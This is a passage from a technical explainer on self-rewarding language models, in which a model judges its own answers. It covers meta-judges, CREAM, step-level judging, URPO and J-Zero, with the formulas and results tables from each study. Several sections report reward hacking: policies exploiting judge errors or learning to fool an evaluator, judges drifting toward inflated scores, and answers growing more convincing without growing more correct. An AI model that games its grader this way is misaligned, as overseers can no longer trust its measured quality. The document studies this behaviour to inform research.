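In a breakdown by topic, the model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell slightly in each round. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the seed prompts, which contained few reasoning tasks. They also think the method mainly teaches a model to make better use of what it already knows. The rubric is probably another cause. None of its five points explicitly depends on the answer being correct, so a clear, well-organized solution with the wrong total could earn most of them.

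GPT-4 did most of the grading, including the win rates and the MT-Bench scores. The average answer became 2.3 times as long between Model 1 and Model 3, so length bias may account for part of the gain. The researchers also graded answers themselves, on only 50 prompts and without knowing which model had written which answer, and they too preferred the later models by wider margins.

Despite the name "self-rewarding," the loop also relied on an outside model. Claude 2, made by Anthropic, compared saved versions of the model during DPO to decide when to stop training. These comparisons may have prevented some of the damage that a fully closed loop would have done.

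### Why a model can learn from its own labels

A model's answers to the same prompt vary in quality. If the model can recognize the better ones, training can make them more common, so the next model may produce on its first attempt an answer that the previous model produced once in four attempts. This requires no new information, but the model can't learn a fact that none of its answers contain.

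The labels don't have to be perfect. Suppose each of 100 pairs contains one right answer and one wrong one, and the model prefers the right answer in 70 of them. Those 70 pairs push the policy toward right answers and the other 30 push it away, so the policy should still improve. If the model prefers the right answer in only 40 pairs, training makes the policy worse.

The rejected answers matter too. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on 11,254 answers that the model had given full marks, without any rejected answers. The resulting model was no better than the one they started with, winning 29% of comparisons and losing 30%.

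The danger is that the errors in a model's labels are related to the errors in its answers. A model that misreads "$8 each" as the price for a pair may misread it again when it grades the solution. If it does, the policy learns to make the mistake more often, and the measured reward goes up.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this on GSM8K, using Qwen3 models with long reasoning switched off. As the policy trained on its own verdicts, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at 20%. Telling the judge to recompute the answer barely helped, as it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the answer it was judging. This remedy suits problems with a definite answer, but it is harder to apply to the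 open-ended requests that Yuan and colleagues trained on.

### How label errors reach the grader

When a separate reward model gives a wrong label, the policy learns something false but the reward model doesn't change. In a self-rewarding loop, the same parameters write and grade, so a bad label can also damage the grader. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, describe the effect of one small training step. If $L_{\text{answer}}$ measures how bad the answers are, $L_{\text{judge}}$ how bad the judging is, and $\eta$ is the step size, then

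$$\Delta L_{\text{judge}} \approx -\eta\,\big\langle \nabla L_{\text{judge}},\, \nabla L_{\text{answer}} \big\rangle$$

If the answer gradient and the judge gradient point in broadly the same direction, a step that improves the answers also improves the judging. This could explain why Yuan and colleagues saw the two improve together. Wrong labels can make the gradients point in opposing directions. A step along the answer gradient then makes the judging worse, and the next round's labels contain more errors. This argument covers only a single step, so it doesn't prove that a loop will collapse.

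To track the problem, Zhu and colleagues define *self-reward fidelity* as the agreement between the model's own rewards and those of a trusted outside judge, measured on answers that the current model writes:

$$\text{SRF} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r(x,y)|\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward the model gives its own answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $o$ is the reward an outside judge gives that answer, both between 0 and 1. With yes/no verdicts, fidelity is the share of answers on which the model and the judge agree. A fixed test set can't measure fidelity, because the answers change as the model trains.

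Their main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and prompts that test whether a model gives safe answers. The outside judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, rated 89.9% of the model's initial answers safe, and 84.8% of the model's own verdicts agreed with GPT-5's. With the model's own labels, the share of safe answers rose to 92.2% over three rounds. When the researchers corrected some of the wrong labels, it rose as high as 95.6%.

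Then they deliberately flipped some of the correct labels in the first round. They also ran a control in which the policy kept learning but a frozen copy of the original model did all the judging. Both versions shared the same first update, so any later difference came from whether the judge could change. The table shows changes in the share of safe answers, in percentage points:

| Initial fidelity | All three rounds, self-judging | Rounds 2 and 3, self-judging | Rounds 2 and 3, frozen judge |
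|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +0.3 | −1.6 | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 | −7.2 | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1% fidelity, nearly all the damage came after the first round, when the model that judged itself lost a further 12.8 points and the one with a frozen judge lost 0.1. The bad labels alone did little harm at this level, and most of the damage came from the feedback through the judge. At 17.0% fidelity, the labels were so bad that scores fell about 30 points in the first round alone, and freezing the judge could only limit the later losses.

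In the row for 76.3%, subtracting the second column from the first shows that the first round raised the share of safe answers by about one point and the next two together lowered it by seven. A developer who tested the model after one round would have seen an improvement and continued the loop.

The fidelity a loop needs depends on the model and the task. Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model, started at 71.8% fidelity on the same safety task, and its share of safe answers fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds without any flipped labels. Qwen3-4B started at 78.5% fidelity on science questions and improved slightly. Zhu and colleagues also found that changing the training prompts alone could make a self-rewarding loop collapse.

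Fidelity can be misleading when most answers are good. At the start of the main experiment, a judge that called every answer safe would have scored 89.9%, better than the model's actual 84.8%. But it would have produced no preference pairs, because it would have given every answer the same score. The small model may have ended up approving nearly every answer, which would explain why its final fidelity, 44.4%, was almost the same as its share of safe answers. A developer should therefore measure fidelity separately on good and bad answers.

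Checking it takes few outside labels. In one test, estimates had a standard deviation of 1.3 points with 128 outside labels and 3.0 points with 32. A drop from 84.8% to 80.6% removed most of the gain in the main experiment, and 32 labels would be too few to detect a drop of that size reliably.

Freezing the judge is the simplest protection, and here it only slightly reduced the share of safe answers. With the original labels, Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.5% safe answers with a frozen judge, compared with 92.2% when it judged itself. Zhu and colleagues propose a less drastic method, which weakens the part of each update that would most affect the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers. This raised the small model's final result from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below its starting point. However, *RecurSE* (2026) found that a checker that learned alongside the judge it was checking outperformed a frozen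 one, so a judge that changes isn't always worse.

### Weighting labels by consistency

Wang, He and colleagues (2024) observed in *CREAM* that a self-rewarding model has to choose between answers even when they are equally good. The resulting label is mostly noise, but DPO treats it as certain. They therefore compare the current model's ranking of the answers with the previous model's, and trust the labels less when the two rankings differ.

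They measure agreement with Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs that both models put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total. The consistency rate is then

$$C = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

and the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{chosen, rejected}) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{rejected, chosen})$$

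Five answers make ten pairs. If the two models agree on eight of them, $\tau$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.8, so DPO in effect trains on a soft label of 0.8. The method averages $C$ over all prompts in a round, so it softens every label equally, whether or not the models agree on that pair.

CREAM's reward is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$, rather than a written judgment. This is the reward implied by DPO. Wang and colleagues chose it because models with about 7 billion parameters were poor judges when prompted. With written judging, their performance began to fall in the first round of self-labeling.

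They tested two such models on five sets of questions in science, social reasoning and mathematics. The table shows average accuracy after two rounds:

| | Before the loop | Ordinary loop | CREAM | External reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 80.24% | 80.71% | 83.37% | 82.12% |
| Llama-2 | 49.35% | 40.08% | 50.51% | 59.35% |

With Llama-3, CREAM did better than an external reward model that had access to the tasks' correct answers. With the weaker Llama-2, CREAM prevented a nine-point loss but gained only about one point, while the external reward model gained ten. Consistency weighting can reduce the harm from bad labels, but the model still needs enough knowledge to label its answers well.

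In the ordinary loop, successive versions of Llama-3 agreed on only 39% of pairs after the first round and 46% after the second, both worse than chance. With CREAM they agreed on 73% and then 92%. The labels could still be wrong, because successive models share most of their parameters and can make the same mistake. Zhu and colleagues found that CREAM slowed the collapse on Llama-3.2-3B but didn't stop it. The share of safe answers fell to 56.4%, compared with 45.4% in the ordinary loop.

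### Judging one step at a time

For mathematics, the weak point of the original method may be the judgment, because a long solution is hard to score consistently out of five. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge of math solutions. Its scores for whole solutions had an agreement of only 0.32 with people's judgments, but agreement was 0.88 when it compared two candidates for a single step.

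Their method uses the second kind of judgment. The model writes six candidates for the next step of a solution, compares them in pairs with written explanations, and counts how often each one wins. The candidate with the most wins becomes the chosen step, and the one with the fewest becomes the rejected step. The model then continues from the chosen step. If all six tie, it goes back one step. DPO trains the model on these pairs, with the problem and the earlier steps as context.

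After three rounds, the average over six math tests had changed as follows:

| Model | Whole-answer scoring | Step-by-step judging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.9% to 53.1% | 51.3% to 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 57.1% to 55.8% | 55.9% to 60.6% |

The averages make the improvement look more certain than it is because they give small tests the same weight as large ones. About four fifths of the 72-billion-parameter model's gain came from two competitions, where it answered three more of 30 questions and five more of 40 correctly. Its accuracy on MATH rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%. The smaller model's result is more convincing, since its accuracy on MATH rose from 69.5% to 73.3%, while whole-answer scoring raised it from 69.0% to 70.2%.

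The model learned to judge steps almost entirely from outside sources. OpenAI's o1 wrote the seed judgments, and Zhang and colleagues kept those that matched the verdicts of a step-level reward model trained on human labels. They also required o1 to give the same verdict when they swapped the order of the two steps. Training on about 4,200 of these judgments raised the smaller model's accuracy as a judge from 57.2% to 92.8%, and after three rounds of self-rewarding it was 92.2%.

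This suggests that the method succeeded instead because the model started the loop as a reliable judge of steps and remained one, which kept its labels good enough to learn from. The experiment doesn't show that a model could become a reliable judge by rewarding itself.

### Pairing answers across generations

Even with accurate labels, a self-rewarding loop can run out of useful pairs, because the model's worst answers improve along with its best. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers in an ordinary loop with Llama-3.1-8B. The gap between the scores shrank to a ninth of its original size over four rounds.

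The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this matters:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the difference between the two answers' implied rewards. When the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$ are nearly the same to the model, the two terms in the last bracket almost cancel, and the model learns very little from the pair.

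Wang and colleagues keep the two answers apart by taking them from different generations of the model. Each round has two phases:

1. The current model and the original model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all of them. Its own best answer becomes the chosen one. The rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of all 14, which may come from the original model. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
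2. The future model writes seven more answers, which the current model also scores. If the best of these beats the chosen answer, it takes its place. DPO then trains the current model on the improved pairs, and the future model is no longer needed.

Each round takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary one, so the researchers compared two of these rounds with four ordinary ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which Yuan and colleagues also used for their win rates, Llama-3.1-8B won 29.44% of comparisons, up from 19.69% with the ordinary loop. On Arena Hard, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.4, up from 21.5 with the ordinary loop.

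This repair restores the strength of the training signal but doesn't make the labels more accurate, since the current model still does all the scoring. Answers from different generations may also differ in superficial ways, such as length or format, and a preference for the newer style would then look like a preference for better answers. A similar problem arose in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, where the judge learned less from pairs in which one answer was obviously bad.

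### What the 2026 guarantee assumes

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model. This seems to contradict the collapses that Zhu and colleagues measured, but the theorem concerns a different reward and a different meaning of "poor". Its reward is the log-probability that the model gives to its own answer:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

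There is no critique, rubric or score. An answer earns a high reward if the model was already likely to write it.

Training on this reward makes the model more confident. As described earlier, the best policy under a drift penalty multiplies each answer's old probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With this reward and $\beta = 1$, that squares every probability before rescaling. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the wrong answer to the streaming problem, $42, and 0.4 to the right one, $34. The wrong answer's probability rises to 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two, and 0.96 after three.

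The theorem gives a limit on how often the model remains unsure of its favorite answer after $T$ rounds:

$$P\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-1/2}$$

Here $y_T^*$ is the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct, and $n$ is the number of answer pairs per round. $\kappa_0$ is the average of 1 divided by the probability that the starting model gives its most likely answer. A model that always gives that answer a probability of 0.5 has a $\kappa_0$ of 2, and one that always gives it 0.01 has a $\kappa_0$ of 100. The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which is how the loop overcomes a poor start. Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round isn't always enough, because its failure rate can be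 as high as roughly $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$.

The proof assumes that the best policy for the reward is among those the model can learn. It also assumes that in every round the model's most likely answer has a probability of at least $c$, and that its log-probability is at least $\gamma$ higher than that of the second most likely answer. The condition on $c$ is hard to meet for long texts. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, and even 10,000 pairs per round would probably be too few to make the limit informative.

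Greater confidence improves accuracy when the most likely answer is usually right, as it often is for a strong model on familiar problems. But the theorem doesn't establish that the most likely answer is right, and it doesn't apply to Yuan and colleagues' loop, where the model scores answers through written judgments and can rate an unlikely answer high or a likely one low.

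## Meta-rewarding: a model that judges its own judgments

Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop trains a model to write better answers, and any improvement in its judging is a side effect. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) suspected that this is why the gains level off. Once the answers become too good for the judge to tell apart, its labels stop helping, or the policy starts to exploit the judge's mistakes.

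Meta-rewarding adds a third role for the model, which already writes answers as the policy and scores them as the judge. As the *meta-judge*, it compares two of its own judgments of the same answer and picks the one it considers more accurate. Those choices become preference labels for training the judge.

### One iteration

Wu and colleagues' starting point was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already tuned to follow instructions. They first fine-tuned it on the judging examples that Yuan and colleagues had built from human rankings. Each iteration then used 5,000 prompts written by another model:

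1. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt.
2. It judged each answer 11 times with the additive rubric from the self-rewarding work, writing a short critique and a score out of five each time. The researchers averaged the scores.
3. From these averages, they chose one pair of answers per prompt, with a correction for length.
4. They also picked the answer whose 11 scores varied the most, because the judge seemed least certain about it.
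5. The meta-judge compared the judgments of that answer two at a time. It saw the question, the answer, the rubric and both judgments, explained which judgment was more accurate, and named a winner.
6. The researchers converted the wins into a rating for each judgment, then paired the highest-rated judgment with the lowest-rated one.
7. DPO trained the model on both kinds of pair.

Meta-rewarding takes a lot of computation. Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, and the meta-judge compares each pair in both orders, so one prompt can require 110 comparisons on top of 77 ordinary judgments. The original self-rewarding loop needed 12 judgments per prompt.

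The experiment ran for four iterations, but only the first two used the meta-judge. The last two used DPO to train the model only on pairs of answers.

### Rating the judgments

Like other judges, a meta-judge can favor whichever text comes first. Wu and colleagues therefore gave less weight to wins in the favored position. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the total wins in first and second position, the weights are

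$$\omega_1 = \frac{w_2}{w_1+w_2}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2}$$

With 60 wins in first position and 40 in second, each first-position win counts as 0.4 and each second-position win as 0.6. The weighted wins for each position then add up to 24.

Because the meta-judge compares each pair in both orders, the weights never change which judgment wins, only how much a tie or a single win counts. A judgment that wins in both orders gets 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and the other gets 0. If the meta-judge picks the first judgment both times, each gets 0.4, which is still a tie. If one of the two comparisons has no readable verdict, the winner of the other comparison gets 0.4 or 0.6 and the loser gets 0.

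The next step gives each judgment $m$ an *Elo score* $\varepsilon_m$, named after the rating system for chess players. The scores are the values that maximize

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log\sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$$

where $B_{mn}$ is the weighted number of times that judgment $m$ beat judgment $n$. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to judgments instead of answers. If every pair of judgments has the same total weight, Elo scores rank the judgments exactly as a simple count of wins would. They are more useful when some comparisons are missing, because they take into account which judgments each one beat.

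The meta-judge also favored long judgments. To keep the judge from becoming wordier, the researchers dropped pairs whose chosen judgment exceeded 1,100 characters in the first iteration or 1,000 in the second.

### Choosing answers by score and length

Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, as Yuan and colleagues did, teaches the policy to write longer answers if the judge favors them. Wu and colleagues instead treated answers with similar scores as equally good and used length to choose between them. With $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ as the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt, a setting $\rho$ defines two tiers:

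$$\text{top: } S \ge (1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min}, \qquad \text{bottom: } S \le (1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}$$

The shortest answer in the top tier becomes the chosen one, and the longest in the bottom tier becomes the rejected one. Suppose the scores run from 3.0 to 4.6 and $\rho$ is 0.4. The top tier starts at 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 3.96, and the bottom tier ends at 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 4.6 = 3.64. Seven answers might then divide like this:

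| Average score | Characters | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 2,600 | Top |
| 4.4 | 2,100 | Top |
| 4.0 | 1,500 | Top, chosen |
| 3.8 | 1,700 | Neither |
| 3.6 | 2,300 | Bottom, rejected |
| 3.2 | 1,900 | Bottom |
| 3.0 | 1,200 | Bottom |

Without length control, the pair would be the answers that scored 4.6 and 3.0, and the chosen answer would be more than twice as long as the rejected one. With length control, the chosen answer is the shorter of the two, but the gap between the scores shrinks from 1.6 to 0.4. Random variation in the judge's scores is therefore more likely to have put the two answers in the wrong order.

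The researchers adjusted $\rho$ during training. For meta-rewarding, it was 0 in the first iteration, 0.32 in the next two and 0.4 in the last. They also ran a self-rewarding baseline with the same length-control method, setting $\rho$ to 0.1 in the last iteration and 0 before that. When they turned length control off in the fourth iteration, the average answer grew by 148 characters under meta-rewarding and by 96 under self-rewarding, so training the judge may have made its length bias worse.

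### What happened to the answers

The researchers evaluated the answers mainly on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena Hard, with GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rates below are corrected for answer length.

| | AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, meta-rewarding | Arena Hard, self-rewarding | Arena Hard, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
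| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.9% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| After the judging examples | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Iteration 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Iteration 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Iteration 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Iteration 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

In this 2024 experiment, meta-rewarding raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 16.5 points. The judging examples account for 2.6 of those points and ordinary self-rewarding for 10.0, leaving at most 3.9 for the meta-judge.

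Even those 3.9 points are hard to attribute to judge training. The two methods were 0.6 points apart after three iterations, and nearly all of the final gap appeared in the fourth, when neither method was training its judge. Earlier judge training could still have helped in that iteration, but the two runs also used different values of $\rho$, and a win rate near 39% on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.7 points. On Arena Hard, the final gap of 1.8 points is smaller than the margin of error of about two points on each score.

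Replacing the self-judge with an external one gave mixed results. When Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, chose the pairs, the win rate after one iteration was 24.6%, slightly below the starting point. Wu and colleagues suspect length bias was the cause. But SPPO, a similar iterative method whose reward model was trained on human and GPT-4 data, reached 38.8% from the same starting model.

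Meta-rewarding improved the answers in 17 of 18 categories of AlpacaEval prompts, though only slightly in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues had found a similar pattern with the same rubric.

### Did the judging improve?

The case for a meta-judge depends on whether it makes the judge more accurate. In one test, each version of the model ranked seven answers written by the original Llama model, and GPT-4 then compared its top and bottom choices. In another, each version ranked answers that people had already ranked, 580 answers to 190 prompts. The table shows how often the model agreed with GPT-4 and with people, counting ties as half:

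| | GPT-4, self-rewarding | GPT-4, meta-rewarding | People, self-rewarding | People, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the judging examples | 61.66% | 61.66% | 63.20% | 63.20% |
| Iteration 1 | 55.17% | 60.06% | 63.04% | 57.73% |
| Iteration 2 | 54.89% | 61.57% | 64.14% | 66.64% |
| Iteration 3 | 61.13% | 63.43% | 60.23% | 63.35% |
| Iteration 4 | 64.44% | 64.50% | 61.48% | 62.96% |

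After the second iteration, Meta-rewarding led the baseline by almost seven points on agreement with GPT-4. By the fourth, the baseline had caught up without any training on pairs of judgments. The meta-judge may have helped the judge improve sooner, but it didn't produce a better final judge on this test.

A third test, on 170 pairs for which GPT-4 had already picked the better answer, is more favorable to meta-rewarding. The final agreement with GPT-4 was 57.4% for meta-rewarding and 53.0% for self-rewarding, a difference of about eight pairs.

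Agreement with people peaked at the second iteration and then fell to slightly below its starting level. Wu and colleagues think it fell because the model's answers had become too different from the human-written ones in the test. The measure also looks noisy, since it dropped by more than five points in one iteration and rose by almost nine in the next. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the improvements as slowing down in later iterations, which understates the loss of all the gains in agreement with human rankings.

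### How the scores drifted upward

After one round of training, the meta-judge's choices depended almost entirely on the scores in the judgments. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63% in the first iteration.

A meta-judge that picks the higher-scoring judgment 98% of the time adds very little. A choice between two judgments can carry at most one bit of information. If the choice follows the higher score 63% of the time, up to 0.95 bits can still reflect something else, such as whether the critique is sound. At 98%, the limit is 0.16 bits. A developer could get nearly the same labels without the meta-judge by always picking the judgment with the higher score.

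DPO on such pairs teaches the judge to give higher scores regardless of quality. To measure this, the researchers had successive versions of the judge score answers from the same model, the original Llama. The average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two iterations.

Preference labels depend only on which answers score higher, so they would stay the same if every score rose by the same amount. But the scale stops at five, so when the average is 4.7, an answer can score at most 0.3 points above it. The judge began giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the instructions called for whole points, and these scores helped separate good answers.

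The meta-judge's position bias also grew. It picked the judgment shown first in 44% of comparisons at the start and in 68% after a round of training. When the two judgments gave the same score, the figure rose from 48% to 88%. A rate of 88% means that at most a quarter of those pairs had the same winner in both orders. The rest were ties, which gave the judge no training signal. Wu and colleagues say this bias hindered further improvement in the third iteration, and they trained the judge only in the first two.

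### What a meta-judge can correct without outside labels

A meta-judge can help with mistakes that the judge makes in some judgments but not others. For example, in three of 11 judgments, the judge might add up the rubric's points wrongly or criticize the answer for a claim it doesn't contain. Such mistakes are easier to notice in a finished judgment than to avoid every time, so the meta-judge can often pick a sound judgment over a flawed one, and the judge can learn from the difference between them.

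Averaging already removes much of this noise from the labels for answers. If the errors in 11 scores are independent, the average varies about 30% as much as a single score. The remaining errors are mostly ones the judgments share, and a meta-judge built from the same model is poorly suited to correct them.

In the streaming problem, a model that always treats "$8 each" as the price of the pair will write 11 judgments that accept the wrong answer of $42, leaving the meta-judge no correct judgment to choose. These judgments probably won't reach the meta-judge anyway, because their scores hardly vary and the method selects the answer whose scores vary most.

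If three of the 11 judgments catch the mistake, the meta-judge can choose between judgments that catch it and judgments that miss it. But it may misread the price in the same way, and after a round of training it would almost always choose the judgment with the higher score, which here is one that accepts the wrong answer.

A fourth role that checks the meta-judge would have the same problem. Detecting shared errors requires evidence from outside the model, such as a known answer or the human ratings that some developers use to train a meta-judge. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the judge's training included direct human evidence only at the start, in the human-ranked examples. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* makes the related point that a self-trained judge's independence depends on what evidence still constrains it.

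### Later attempts to train both roles

Developers have continued to train single models to both answer and judge. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train*, jianyuh's (2026) notes on the DeepSeek-V4 technical report, the model serves as its own generative reward model on tasks that are hard to verify. Its training improves answering and judging together, with little human labeling.

In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that meta-rewarding improves the judge using only data from the model itself. Their method uses GRPO to train the model at both answering and judging, but gives the judge outside labels. The training data combines problems with checkable answers, sets of answers with a known ranking, and open-ended requests.

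For a ranked set, the model scores all the answers, and its reward is how closely its ranking agrees with the known one, measured with Kendall's tau as in CREAM. For an open-ended request, the model writes eight answers, scores them all in one prompt, and uses those scores as the rewards. Open-ended requests are added only after 100 training steps, when the model has had some practice judging.

The researchers tested several mixes on Qwen2.5-7B, starting from the base model without instruction tuning:

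| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 57.22 |
| Checkable problems and open-ended requests | 62.39 |
| Ranked answers and open-ended requests | 84.70 |
| Ranked answers and checkable problems | 85.15 |
| Separate generative reward model, ranked answers only | 83.55 |

Without ranked answers, the model remained a poor judge. Lu and colleagues conclude that, at least for a base model, self-generated rewards are not enough to produce a reliable judge. Their result doesn't conflict with that of Wu and colleagues, who started with an instruction-tuned model and human-ranked judging examples. The score of 85.15 isn't evidence for self-rewarding, because that mix had no open-ended requests and the model never scored its own answers.

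Training on all three kinds of material gave the best AlpacaEval score, 44.84, compared with 42.24 for a policy trained with the separate generative reward model. The average over six math tests was also higher (35.66 against 32.66). With Qwen3-8B, the gain on AlpacaEval was similar, but the math average was slightly lower than with the separate model.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge without human labels by labelling pairs of answers according to how they were produced. A challenger model learns to write tasks that a solver model answers badly, while the solver learns to answer them. The method labels the solver's answer to each task as better than the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer. It also labels an answer assembled from separately solved subtasks as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt. The judge trains on both kinds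 of pair, and its own scores are not used to assign the labels.

The researchers checked these labels with Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. It agreed with 88% of the solver-over-challenger labels in the first iteration and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. It agreed with 21% of the subtask labels in the first iteration and less than half until the fourth, but later with 70–80%. Many of the early subtask labels were therefore probably wrong, since breaking up a task helps only if the solver can handle the parts.

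With Qwen3-4B, the full method kept improving for ten iterations, while a version with a frozen judge kept pace for about three and then leveled off. By the end, updating the judge accounted for 1.7 of the 9.5 points gained on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 of the 11.2 points gained on open-ended tasks.

Zhu and colleagues found that freezing the judge protected a self-rewarding loop from collapse, but in their loop the model's own verdicts supplied the training labels, so errors could feed back into the judge. J-Zero's labels can also be wrong, but the judge's mistakes don't make them less accurate.

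J-Zero starts with an off-the-shelf reward model already trained on preference data. Training inside the loop also improved this judge's results on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models. However, the judge is a scalar model, and Chu and colleagues leave repeating the experiment with a critique-writing judge to future work.

Other developers keep the judge fixed and train the criteria it applies. In *EvoLM* (2026), a rubric generator writes criteria for each question, and the fixed judge uses them to score answers. The generator receives a reward when the scores rank pairs of the policy's answers correctly. This removes the incentive behind the score drift in meta-rewarding, because raising both scores in a pair doesn't change their order. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a similar setup where Qwen3-8B supplies both the policy and the rubric generator,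 and the frozen judge has only 1.7 billion parameters.

A single model can also simultaneously learn to answer and to write rubrics. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) calculates a separate advantage for each role before combining the updates, so a reward for a good rubric doesn't affect how the method rates the solutions.

Training a judge inside the loop doesn't by itself make it more accurate. In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), the judge writes an analysis and a score without a known answer, and an important part of its training is a reward for output that a program can parse. This reward keeps the loop running, but the judge gets it for any correctly formatted score, even a wrong one.

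A small amount of outside evidence may be enough to keep a loop stable. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) studied rewards based on an evaluator's written judgments of a policy's answers. Using the policy as its own evaluator did not noticeably hurt the results, but with prolonged training, policies learned to fool the evaluator. Stopping early reduced the problem, as did adding known correct answers for a small part of the training.

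## Training a judge by reinforcement learning on its verdicts

A judge that imitates filtered critiques learns only from judgments with the right verdict, although the wrong ones could teach it what to avoid. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) used both in *Generative Reward Models*. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compare pairs of answers where the better one was already known, writing a critique before each verdict. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of judgments, using one that picked the better answer as the chosen text and one that picked the worse answer as the rejected text.

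The researchers first trained the judge on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 pairs of answers to general requests. On new pairs from the same set, the DPO-trained judge was right 73.9% of the time, about the same as a scalar reward model. The untrained judge scored 67.8%, and a judge fine-tuned only on the correct judgments scored 67.4%. On RewardBench, which differs from the training data, the DPO-trained judge scored 81.9%, compared with 77.8% for the untrained judge and 78.9% for the best model trained on the same labels without critiques.

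The contrast was sharper when the models were trained on UltraInteract, a set of math, coding and logic problems. On new pairs from that set, the scalar model was right about 94% of the time and the judge 90.2%. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the scalar model did worse than chance, while the judge scored 87.2%. The scalar model had apparently learned cues that worked only on UltraInteract.

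The source of the critiques also affected accuracy. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate GPT-4's judgments, its accuracy on UltraFeedback was 62.9%, lower than with no training. Two more rounds of training on its own correct judgments raised this to 71.7%. A judge trained on critiques written with knowledge of the correct verdict did well on UltraFeedback but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that a judge does badly on new tasks when it has been trained on reasoning unlike its own.

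### One group of eight judgments

Most later methods use GRPO, which samples fresh judgments throughout training. Suppose a judge compares two solutions to the streaming problem, one that gets $34 (the right answer) and one that gets $42. It writes eight judgments, and five choose the $34 solution. If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The advantages are

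$$\hat{A}_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-0.625}{0.484} = 0.77, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0-0.625}{0.484} = -1.29$$

A reward of −1 for a wrong verdict, which some developers use, would give exactly the same advantages.

Suppose that only two of the eight judgments are sound and the other six are guesses, three of which are right. Filtering by verdict would keep the three lucky guesses. GRPO gives them the same advantage as the sound judgments, 0.77, but it gives the wrong guesses −1.29, so guesses average −0.26 and should become rarer. DPO also discourages wrong judgments, which may be why it helped Mahan and colleagues' judge when imitation didn't.

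### Making judgment problems from ordinary prompts

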